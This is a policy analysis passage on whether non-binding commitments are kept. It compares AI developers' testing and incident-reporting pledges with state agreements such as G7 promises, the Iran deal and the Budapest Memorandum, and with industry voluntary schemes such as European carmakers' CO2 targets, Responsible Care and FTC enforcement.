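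This fits neither side of the compliance dispute neatly. On Chayes and Chayes' view, late reports should come mainly from small developers or from schemes that never define an incident. OpenAI is large, but the 2023 and 2024 pledges did not define one, and OpenAI notified New South Wales much faster once it had been told what Australia expected. Downs and colleagues would expect a well-staffed developer to stay silent when a report would harm it and nobody else could have discovered the incident. OpenAI did report the Medicare incident, so the strongest version of that prediction, that such developers always stay silent, failed at least once.

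Developers may have found incidents that they never reported. If a developer found ten break-ins and reported only the four that victims would probably have noticed, outsiders could not tell it apart from a developer that found four and reported them all. METR could not check for this, because its agreement excluded the question of whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to check, if their access includes the records of old tests.

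Governments also affect the incentive to report. Albanese had good grounds for his anger, but OpenAI reported itself and then faced a public rebuke and talk of criminal charges. Another developer could conclude that OpenAI should have said nothing. Australia's planned reporting law may make silence less attractive, since companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties.

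A promise to report incidents soon after discovering them also gives a developer a reason not to look for them. OpenAI learned of the breach about three months after it happened and notified New South Wales two days later. A developer that never reviewed its old tests could keep the same promise without reporting anything. Australia would be better protected if developers promised to search the records of every test that can reach the internet and to finish each search by a set date.

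## How well have states kept non-binding agreements with one another?

Few of the promises that AI developers have made to governments have become hard to keep. States have relied on non-binding agreements with one another for much longer, so more of their agreements have been tested in this way.

Non-binding agreements between states are very common. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than 800 joint statements that the United States issued with other governments over about three decades, and more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements. They filed requests with more than twenty agencies and sued three departments to get the documents. The Defense Department alone identified 6,000 documents that might qualify, but had handed over only several hundred by the time the study was finished. Even in this incomplete set, non-binding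 agreements were beginning to outnumber binding ones by 2016.

Most of the formal agreements cover routine cooperation between agencies. About 57 percent provide for regulatory cooperation and 53 percent for exchanging information. In one, Canada and the United States agreed to work together against alcohol and tobacco smuggling. If either side stops cooperating, the other can stop too, and neither loses much.

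A deal is riskier when one side performs first, and Bradley and colleagues think a binding agreement may be better in such cases. The US aviation agency requires a binding agreement whenever money or staff will change hands. Splitting the deal into small steps can also reduce the risk. In 1997 the United States pledged Russia $10 million to modify reactors that produced plutonium, and it raised the pledge twice, to $80.8 million by January 2000.

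Officials often choose between binding and non-binding agreements according to how much they care whether the agreement is carried out. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency preferred non-binding agreements because the agency might lose its funding and be unable to deliver. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission preferred binding agreements for sharing information because they put more emphasis on the commitment. If states save binding agreements for the promises that matter most, a high rate of compliance with non-binding ones may only mean that those promises were easier to keep.

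Bradley and colleagues did not measure compliance. Nobody could measure it for all these agreements while agencies keep so many of them private. A US law that took effect in September 2023 requires the government to publish some significant ones, but it exempts those made by the military and the intelligence agencies.

### What do the G7's compliance scores measure?

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, makes many non-binding promises at its yearly summits. Volunteers in a research group at the University of Toronto have graded a selection of them since 1996. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average score of 80 percent on 20 of the 148 promises made at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. It grades the European Union as well as the seven governments.

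That percentage includes generous credit for partial compliance. The group gives a member 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and −1 for none, then converts these scores into 100, 50 and 0 percent. Of the 160 grades, 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial and 9 for none, so by the group's own standard, members fully kept their promises about two-thirds of the time.

Some of the best scores were for promises that required little. All eight members fully complied with a promise to promote investment in quantum technology. The lowest score, 31 percent, was for a promise to produce a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with minimum criteria, and no member fully complied. But vague wording didn't guarantee a good score. A promise to foster "a common understanding" of how governments persecute their critics abroad scored only 56 percent.

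The grading rules can raise or lower the scores. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), analysts don't have to show that a promise caused a government's action, so a government that fulfils one by chance can still get credit. Repeating a promise in public counts as a weak form of compliance. But a member gets −1 if analysts find no evidence that it acted, even if it acted without publicity. The scores also depend on which promises analysts choose. They look mainly for important ones, but they may also favour those that governments can fulfil within a year and that leave plenty of public information.

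The scores vary by subject and period. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit, gives an average on trade of 52 percent for summits from 1975 to 2003 and 78 percent for those from 2004 to 2024. On climate change, it gives an average of 74 percent, based on 103 of the 571 promises leaders have made. Governments may have become more reliable on trade, or they may have started making easier promises, and the scores alone can't show which.

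*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) reports average compliance of 92 percent with the G7's AI promises and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. But this average covers only four of the 57 AI promises that G7 leaders made from 2018 to 2024. One of the four, which scored 100 percent, was a promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", which a government could break only by abandoning the subject.

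The G7 Research Group's compliance scores are more informative about the effect of a change of government. Between the interim and final grades for the 2024 summit, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president and the US score fell from 95 to 75 percent, while every other member's score rose or stayed the same. The promises had not changed, so the new administration's policies are the most likely explanation.

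### Which promises do states tend to keep?

Case studies can show more about why states comply. In the 1990s the legal scholar Dinah Shelton directed a three-year project for the American Society of International Law on soft law in human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance. Shelton's preliminary conclusions, as de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999), in *Commitment and Compliance*, report them, were that states comply better when:

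- the promise is specific
- it asks them to refrain from something rather than to do something
- others can respond in kind
- somebody monitors the result
- the promise is linked to binding law

United Nations resolutions against large-scale driftnet fishing, which catches dolphins and turtles along with fish, met most of these conditions. Their text was clear, and compliance was high. But a 1992 United States law also allowed it to ban fish imports from countries whose fleets kept using the nets, so fishing nations risked losing exports if they ignored the resolutions. Nearly all the soft law in Shelton's project was tied to binding law in some way, which makes it hard to tell how well a non-binding promise works by itself.

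The project also selected agreements that the parties meant to keep, so its results provide little evidence about promises that governments make for show. Where compliance was poor, as with environmental norms among Pacific Rim countries, the causes included a lack of leadership and follow-up.

A promise can also matter even if some parties break it. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act on security and human rights in Europe. They did not intend it to be legally binding, but they declared "their determination to act in accordance with" it, as *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* recounts. The Soviet Union and its allies continued to persecute dissidents, but the dissidents could now quote their own governments' promises. Bradley and colleagues note that many people believe this helped to bring down the Soviet Union.

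Non-binding promises may also be more ambitious than treaties. Kal Raustiala and David Victor, who both worked on a large study of environmental agreements in the 1990s, argued that governments accept clearer and more demanding targets when missing them would not break the law. In 1987, for example, ministers from countries around the North Sea promised to halve the amount of certain pollutants reaching it by 1995. Several countries met the target for phosphorus, but nearly all missed the one for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. Countries might have complied better with a treaty simply because they would have insisted on a lower target.

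Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* treats an agreement's legal form, how much it demands of the parties and how compliance is reviewed as separate choices. Negotiators can write a binding treaty that requires no change, or a non-binding pledge that is demanding and closely monitored. Binding and non-binding agreements therefore often differ in their demands and review arrangements as well as their legal form, which complicates comparisons between them.

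Governments still fear missing targets that are not legally binding. In *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, Tørstad and Wiborg modelled how governments choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement. They argue that a government unsure of how far it can cut emissions will promise less, because voters and other countries will blame it if it falls short. Victor, in *Enforcing International Law*, did not think non-binding promises would be enough for every environmental problem, and warned that the evidence for managing without strong enforcement was misleading and did not apply to global warming.

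### Do binding treaties work any better?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail. It analysed 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not.

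Of the design features the review examined, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion, seemed to make treaties in those other areas more effective. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by Global Strategy Lab, the research group behind the review, reports that provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no link to effectiveness. Shelton, by contrast, considered monitoring crucial. The two findings may be compatible, because monitoring could help states keep a promise even if keeping it has little effect on the underlying problem.

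Hoffman's review and the G7 scores don't show that states keep non-binding promises better than treaties, because they measure different things. The review measures whether treaties had their intended effects, while the G7 graders assess whether governments acted consistently with their promises. States can comply with a treaty that fails to achieve its aim. Members of the international whaling convention once kept fully to their quotas, but whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high.

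The review still weakens the assumption that a promise works because it is legally binding. Where treaties had an effect, it seemed to come from governments adopting new norms through contact with one another (socialisation) rather than from slower legal processes. If socialisation is the main mechanism, a non-binding agreement might achieve much of what a treaty does.

At least one non-binding agreement between states seems to have had little effect on policy. A World Health Organization code asks countries to recruit foreign health workers ethically, partly to avoid draining poorer countries of doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined four high-income countries eleven months and four years after the code's adoption. Both times, most interviewees said the code had led to no significant policy changes. They might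 have missed gradual changes, but four years is a long time to see no significant ones.

### Five promises that became costly

Five prominent agreements show more clearly than averages what happens when a party would gain by breaking its word. They are a biased sample, because agreements usually become famous by failing spectacularly or succeeding unusually well. A less prominent agreement, such as the one between Canada and the United States on smuggling, could have worked well for years or lapsed without outsiders noticing. Large powers took part in all five, so the cases are also a poor guide to how small states behave. And because their outcomes are well known, it is easy to pick a feature of each agreement and call it the cause of the outcome.

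### Iran's nuclear deal, 2015

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. One limit was that Iran would keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to a level far below that needed for a bomb. The Obama administration described the unsigned text as a political commitment, because Congress was unlikely to approve a treaty. Majorities in both houses voted against the deal but could not stop it.

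The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked whether Iran was keeping its commitments. Its inspectors measured stocks, monitored equipment and reported every few months. They found that Iran kept to the main limits, although its stock of heavy water, used in some reactors, slightly exceeded the agreed amount twice in 2016.

President Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. No inspector had reported a major Iranian breach. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some of the economic benefits, then exceeded the uranium limit in July 2019. It argued that the text allowed it to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned.

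Iran therefore kept a demanding promise for as long as it was getting something in return, and for about a year afterward. The United States broke the agreement openly, so better verification would not have helped. A treaty would have been harder for Obama to get and might not have bound Trump either, since American presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

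### Commercial hacking by China, 2015

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. They did not ban spying for national security. The United States said it already did not steal secrets for American companies, so the promise required little of it and much more of China. Each government announced the agreement separately, and Bradley and colleagues note that the underlying text had still not been disclosed eight years later.

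The two governments agreed to hold regular talks but set up no inspections. Evidence of compliance came from intelligence agencies and private security companies. One of those companies, FireEye, reported in 2016 that network break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

The agreement can't explain all of that decline, which began in 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. Shortly before Xi's visit, American officials also let it be known that they were preparing sanctions. China may have made its promise, and at first kept it, largely to avoid those sanctions.

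By late 2018, during the two countries' trade war, US officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. That December, prosecutors charged two more alleged hackers, and China denied the accusations. The dispute is partly about motive. If a Chinese agency steals the design of a jet engine, it may want to learn about a rival's air force, help a Chinese manufacturer, or both. Only theft meant to help a company would break the promise, and outsiders can rarely prove the motive.

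### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts. They signed no agreement, and neither side could inspect the other's warheads.

The Soviet Union collapsed within three months. Boris Yeltsin's government in Russia repeated and extended Gorbachev's promises, and by May 1992 it had brought the tactical weapons stationed in other former Soviet republics back to Russia. The United States completed its withdrawals that year.

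Both governments wanted these cuts because they feared that warheads might go missing as the Soviet Union broke up. Keeping the promise became less attractive to Russia later, when its conventional forces weakened and NATO expanded. Since at least 2004, American officials have complained that Russia did not finish eliminating its ground-launched warheads. Without inspections, outsiders can't establish how many it kept. The withdrawals succeeded even though they rested on two speeches, but it is doubtful whether Russia fully kept its promise to destroy the warheads, which was harder to observe.

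### Bank capital standards, from 1988

The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, has no power to make law. In 1988 its members agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with more of it is less likely to fail. But holding more capital can also make a bank less profitable, so a country that kept its requirements low could give its banks an advantage.

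Members of the Basel Committee turned its 1988 bank capital standard into national rules, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted it. Banks had commercial reasons to comply, since foreign regulators and lenders might distrust a bank that didn't. The United States and Britain had also put pressure on Japan by agreeing in 1987 on a joint standard that they could have applied to foreign banks.

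Members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision have reviewed one another's rules since 2012 and published the results. In 2014 reviewers judged the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted many contracts between banks and companies from one of the capital charges. The EU kept the exemption and faced no penalty.

The latest set of standards has been harder to implement. Members had agreed to start applying it in January 2023, after a one-year delay for the pandemic. American regulators did not publish draft rules until that July, then backed away from them after intense lobbying by banks. Britain postponed its start to 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. Countries have thus kept the basic promise for decades but delayed or softened its most expensive parts.

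### Ukraine's security assurances, 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and had sent all the warheads to Russia by June 1996.

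The memorandum's legal status is contested. American officials have called it a political commitment, and its drafters chose the word "assurances" over the stronger "guarantees". Ukraine treats it as binding and registered it with the United Nations as a treaty in 2014.

Russia broke the Budapest Memorandum openly, so detecting the breach didn't require inspectors. Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, refused to join the consultations the memorandum provides for, and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian officials argued that the change of government in Kyiv had altered the situation, and that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. The text doesn't support the second argument, since it rules out the use of any weapons against Ukraine except in self-defence or in line with the UN Charter.

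The United States and Britain arguably kept their own promises, which did not commit them to fight for Ukraine. A clearly binding text might not have restrained Russia either, because Russia was already bound by the UN Charter and by a 1997 friendship treaty in which it and Ukraine recognised their shared border.

### What separates the kept promises from the broken ones?

| Agreement | How others could check | Could both sides still withhold something? | Result |
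|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | International inspectors | Yes | US left in 2018; Iran exceeded limits from 2019 |
| US–China hacking | Intelligence and private companies | Yes | Hacking fell, then a dispute |
| Tactical weapons | No agreed inspections | Yes | Withdrawals carried out; Russian destruction uncertain |
| Basel standards | Published rules and peer review | Yes | Widely adopted, often late or in part |
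| Budapest | An invasion was obvious | Ukraine had little left after 1996 | Russia broke it in 2014 |

Verification doesn't explain well why states kept some of these agreements and broke others. The two clearest breaches, by the United States in 2018 and Russia in 2014, were both public. Inspectors gave other governments good reason to believe that Iran was complying, and probably made secret cheating harder, but they could not stop a government from openly breaking its promise.

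Reciprocity fits the record better. Basel's members still want access to one another's markets, and Britain waited for the United States because its banks would otherwise bear a cost that their rivals avoided. Iran could respond to renewed sanctions by enriching more uranium. Ukraine had already handed over its warheads and could not threaten to take them back. Bradley and colleagues think that deals like Ukraine's, in which one side performs first, may need to be binding. But reciprocity did not save the Iran deal, because Trump thought the United States would do better without it.

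Some non-binding agreements survive a change of government. Yeltsin adopted the nuclear cuts Gorbachev had promised, even though the Soviet Union no longer existed, but Trump abandoned Obama's deal with Iran. The difference was probably that Yeltsin wanted the cuts too, whereas Trump had attacked the deal before taking office. A promise is safer if the opposition also supports it, and Obama made the Iran deal non-binding because he lacked that support.

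Some of the good results, but not all, can be explained by promises that required little of the parties. Washington and Moscow both wanted to secure tactical weapons in 1991, so the withdrawals provide little evidence of whether either would have kept a promise that went against its interests. Iran accepted much more demanding limits and observed them while it received sanctions relief. Five cases are too few to weigh these explanations precisely. Still, in all five, compliance weakened after at least one party came to value the benefits less or mind the burdens more, as the repeated-game model predicts.

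### How do AI promises compare?

The testing agreements between CAISI and AI developers most resemble the routine agreements between agencies that Bradley and colleagues collected, since either side can stop cooperating if the other does. The CAISI agreements have also survived one change of government, and the Trump administration, like Yeltsin, apparently wanted what its predecessor had arranged.

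The September 2026 accord has the specific tasks and dates that most G7 promises lack. AI promises look weaker in two other respects. Shelton found that states are easier to regulate than private actors, and most AI promises come from companies. Many also require companies to do something, such as run tests or report incidents, whereas states more readily keep promises not to do something.

No AI developer faces anything like the IAEA's inspections in Iran. The METR staff inside Anthropic are the closest equivalent, but Anthropic invited them. The United States has not turned the main AI pledges into rules for the whole industry, whereas Basel's members did this with their capital standard. A bank supervisor can order a bank to raise more capital, but CAISI can't order a developer to submit a model.

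Reciprocity between developers and governments is also uneven. The US government needs developers' cooperation, but it can harm them far more than they can harm it, as Anthropic's experience in June 2026 showed. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, can offer developers expertise but has little to withhold if one of them skips a test. A developer that had handed over a model's weights would have less leverage, much like Ukraine after 1996, though it could still withhold its next model.

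AI developers and governments also have less time to make a habit of keeping their promises. Basel's members gave themselves more than four years to meet the 1988 standard. In AI, the incentive to break a promise may change several times before officials finish writing the rules for keeping it. Even if the companies' incentives stay the same, the US government's may change when a new president takes office in January 2029.

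## How well have other industries kept voluntary agreements with governments?

A government can usually replace a company's promise with a law, which it can't do with another state's promise. The threat of a law has persuaded whole industries to make commitments, but less reliably to keep them. European carmakers are a good example because in 1998 they promised to meet a numerical target by a set year, which required expensive changes to their cars.

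### The carmakers' promise of 1998

In the mid-1990s the environment ministers of the European Union wanted to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre (g/km) in 1995 to 120 g/km by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked the carmakers' association, ACEA, for a voluntary commitment. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructed the negotiations from industry archives and found that the Commission had the stronger bargaining position.

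ACEA first offered a cut of 9.5 percent by 2005, which the Commission rejected as "business as usual". At a workshop in Strasbourg in February 1998, the Commission presented ideas for a law, including trade bans and financial penalties for models that used too much energy. Carmakers also expected the European Parliament to tighten any bill, perhaps to 90 g/km. Three weeks later ACEA offered 140 g/km by 2008, a cut of about 25 percent, and the two sides reached an agreement in July. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same figure for 2009 after the Commission gave them a choice between volunteering and facing a law.

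The annual averages for ACEA's members come from the European Commission's monitoring data, except for the 1995 figure, which is Milor's.

| Year | Average emissions (g/km) | Target (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186.5 | |
| 2000 | 170.4 | |
| 2003 | 163.7 | 165–170 |
| 2007 | 158.1 | |
| 2008 | 153.3 | 140 |

The carmakers met their interim target for 2003 two years early, which suggests the target was easy. To reach 140 g/km from there, they had to cut emissions by about 4.7 g/km a year, but over the next four years they cut them by only 1.4 g/km a year. After the 2003 figures came out, a Commission source told Just Auto that ACEA would miss the target "by a little bit", at 145 to 148 g/km, but that it was "politically incorrect to say it". Even that forecast was too optimistic, and by 2008 the carmakers had made about 70 percent of the promised cut.

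A change in the test procedure explains very little of the carmakers' shortfall. According to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010), the Commission used to correct for the change by 0.7 percent when it assessed them. That correction is about 1 g/km, and the carmakers missed their target by 13 g/km.

Nearly half of the improvement after 2003 came in 2008, after the Commission had proposed a law. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes the fuel-saving models that appeared in 2008 to the coming law, record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions. The voluntary promise may therefore account for even less than the 70 percent.

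The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the promise with a binding average of 130 g/km, phased in from 2012 to 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target, based on the weight of its cars, and had to pay for exceeding it. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *CO2 from passenger cars* (2012), the payment from 2019 would be €95 per car registered for each g/km over the target. A company that registered a million cars and exceeded its target by 2 g/km would owe €190 million.

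Emissions fell faster once the law had passed. The average for all new cars, including Japanese and Korean ones, was 153.5 g/km in 2008. It fell 5.1 percent to 145.7 in 2009, according to the European Commission (2010), and to 140.3 in 2010, according to official data republished by Pick-upau (2011), a Brazilian environmental group. The industry came within a fraction of a gram of its old target two years late, before any payments were due. The recession and government subsidies for new cars also affected what people bought, so the drop can't all be attributed to the law. These figures come from laboratory tests, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road was growing.

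### Why the threat of a law wasn't enough

Carmakers still feared a law after 1998. Milor quotes an industry document whose author believed the Commission had binding texts ready in case ACEA acted in bad faith. The fear was reasonable, because in 2003 the EU turned another of ACEA's voluntary agreements, made two years earlier on pedestrian safety, into a directive.

ACEA's commitment gave each company little reason to do its share. German makers of large cars had insisted on a collective promise, and ACEA reported only the average for all its members. Milor found no sign that the members had secretly divided up the work. If a company with a tenth of the market cut its own average emissions by 20 g/km, the industry's average would fall by only 2 g/km. If the others did nothing, that company would face the same law as everyone else.

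The threat was also less immediate than it had been in Strasbourg. Denmark wanted the Commission to draft a law in 1998 so that it would be ready if ACEA failed, but others rejected this as a sign of bad faith. The Commission later turned down the Parliament's request for a legal framework for a similar reason. When it announced in February 2007 that it would legislate, the first year in which a carmaker could owe anything was still almost five years away. In 1998, by contrast, carmakers could avoid an imminent law just by making a promise.

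### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry made a looser pledge, to the public rather than to a government. In 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care. It required every member to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

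In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each facility, they added up the reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared the total with the amount expected from a facility of that size in the same part of the industry.

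Firms with worse pollution records were more likely to be members, and members did not improve faster than non-members. In some statistical models members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Because the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction since joining, even though non-members were improving at least as fast.

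Later research found a worse result for pollution but a better one for safety. An early draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger), noted that few plants in King and Lenox's data had changed their membership status, which made any effect hard to detect. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used other methods to account for the kinds of firm that join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants by one method and 0.66 by another.

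The size of the safety benefit is uncertain, but members would plausibly work harder to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while few people notice a slight increase in chemical emissions. Accidents also hurt other firms' reputations. Barnett and King found that this harm decreased after the industry set up its self-regulatory body, so members gained some protection whether or not they polluted less.

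### What outside certification added

Critics had long blamed the programme's weakness on self-assessment, and from 2005 members had to have outside auditors certify them. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

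The auditors probably had little effect because they checked companies' management systems rather than their emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), explains that a company had to show that it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the standard set no level of emissions. A plant could pass with a well-run system and modest goals. The outside auditors in the AI accord of September 2026 could have just as little effect if they check only whether a company has controls, and not whether they work.

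### Twitter leaves the disinformation code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is an example of a voluntary agreement that a technology company later left. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others first signed it in 2018, after the European Commission pressed them to act. They promised, among other things, to make political advertising more transparent and to stop people who spread disinformation from earning money through adverts. A stronger version in June 2022 contained 44 commitments and required regular reports.

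Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon dismissed most of its staff. When the signatories published their first reports under the new code in February 2023, the Commission criticised Twitter's for lacking data. Twitter withdrew in May. The code had no penalty for leaving, and the new owner had little attachment to a promise the previous management had made. A new government may abandon its predecessor's agreements in the same way.

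Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, responded that Twitter could run but couldn't hide. The EU had already passed the Digital Services Act, which from August 2023 required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The code had also covered adverts and access for researchers, so the EU used the law to enforce some of the commitments Twitter had abandoned, but only two and a half years after it left the code.

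Twitter left the code even though a binding law was only three months away. Companies may even accept a demanding commitment while nobody enforces it, then drop it when a regulator is about to start using it. In January 2025, when the EU was about to give the code a formal role under the Digital Services Act, Google told the Commission that it would drop the commitments on fact-checking.

### Why the nuclear operators' scheme worked

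American nuclear operators have a better record. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that same year to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It is also an industry scheme rather than a promise to the government, but a government agency with real powers backs it.

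That agency is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the agency its assessment of a plant, and in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored the institute therefore risked losing its plant's income within months, while the carmakers risked only a law that would apply to all of them years later.

The industry had other advantages that would be hard to copy. It had few operators, and because the government regulated their business, a careful operator was less likely to lose customers to a careless one. Each operator also knew that another serious accident anywhere in the country could threaten its own plants. We can't tell from Rees's judgement how much each of these mattered, but the inspectors would probably have had much less influence without the agency's power to close a plant.

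Voluntary programmes without such a threat have produced more disputed results. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008) cite one study that credited the programme with significant reductions and another that argued the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time. The agency measured progress from 1988, so companies got credit for cuts they made before the programme began. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Europe and Japan can use the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join such programmes. The carmakers' agreement suggests that the threat also has to last after they join.

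### Do voluntary agreements delay regulation?

Critics of voluntary agreements argue that their main effect is to postpone a law, and the carmakers' agreement is strong evidence for this. Ministers had wanted 120 g/km by 2010 at the latest, but the first binding limit was 130, and it did not apply to every new car until 2015. An ordinary law might well have been stricter. The Parliament used its vote to tighten the EU's 1998 rules on other pollutants from cars, but it had no vote on ACEA's promise.

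A voluntary programme may also weaken the enforcement of existing laws. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that chemical firms in the voluntary Responsible Care programme received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than other chemical firms, and possibly more lenient ones. If inspectors take membership as a sign of good behaviour, a company can benefit from joining without improving its conduct.

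But it is unclear whether Europe would have had a strict carbon dioxide law much sooner without the agreement. Member states had rejected proposals for emissions-based road taxes in 1992 and 1995, and the Commission's industry department was willing from the start to give up the 120 g/km target. The government and Commission archives that could settle this are still closed.

Defenders reply that a voluntary agreement shows regulators what is feasible. Because of the carmakers' agreement, the EU began in 2000 to collect emissions data on every new car, and the 2009 law built on that system. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, has much in common with the accident-prevention rules that Congress later added to the Clean Air Act. According to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the programme's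 original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002.

Regulators did learn from ACEA's promise how to monitor a fleet of cars, but the reply is less convincing about ambition, because a missed target doesn't show that the target was impossible. Carmakers came close to it only two years after the deadline, so they could probably have kept the original promise if they'd had a stronger reason to.

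## What makes a non-binding commitment harder to break?

A government can sometimes give a company a stronger reason to keep a commitment without passing a new law. Laws on advertising and share sales already penalise some misleading promises, and careful drafting makes a breach easier to notice.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the usual test is whether the company made a material claim, omission or promise that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

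An AI company would probably be liable if it advertised that outside experts tested every model and then skipped the tests, since a hospital might have chosen the model because of that claim. The FTC would have a weaker case if the company gave CAISI a model two weeks late, because hardly anyone chooses a chatbot based on when an agency received it. A change of plan is also hard to punish. A company that promises in May to run a test in October, and intends to run it, has not deceived anyone at that point. If it announces in September that it has dropped the test, its customers know not to expect it.

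The Cato Institute argues that the September 2026 accord could still constrain the companies, because they made their commitments in public and the FTC could punish them for breaking their word. But it also asks who would decide whether a company's internal controls are "robust", the word the accord uses. Without an answer, a company with weak controls could say it had kept its promise, and the FTC would have to prove otherwise.

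Even a clear case would usually bring a weak remedy. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid no fine in 2011 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An AI company could release many generations of models in eight years, so a penalty that distant may not deter it much.

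An FTC order may not last, either. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the order conflicted with the White House's AI Action Plan (Mintz, 2026). The Rytr case was about a tool that could write fake reviews, not a broken promise, but a later commission could cancel an order on AI safety in the same way.

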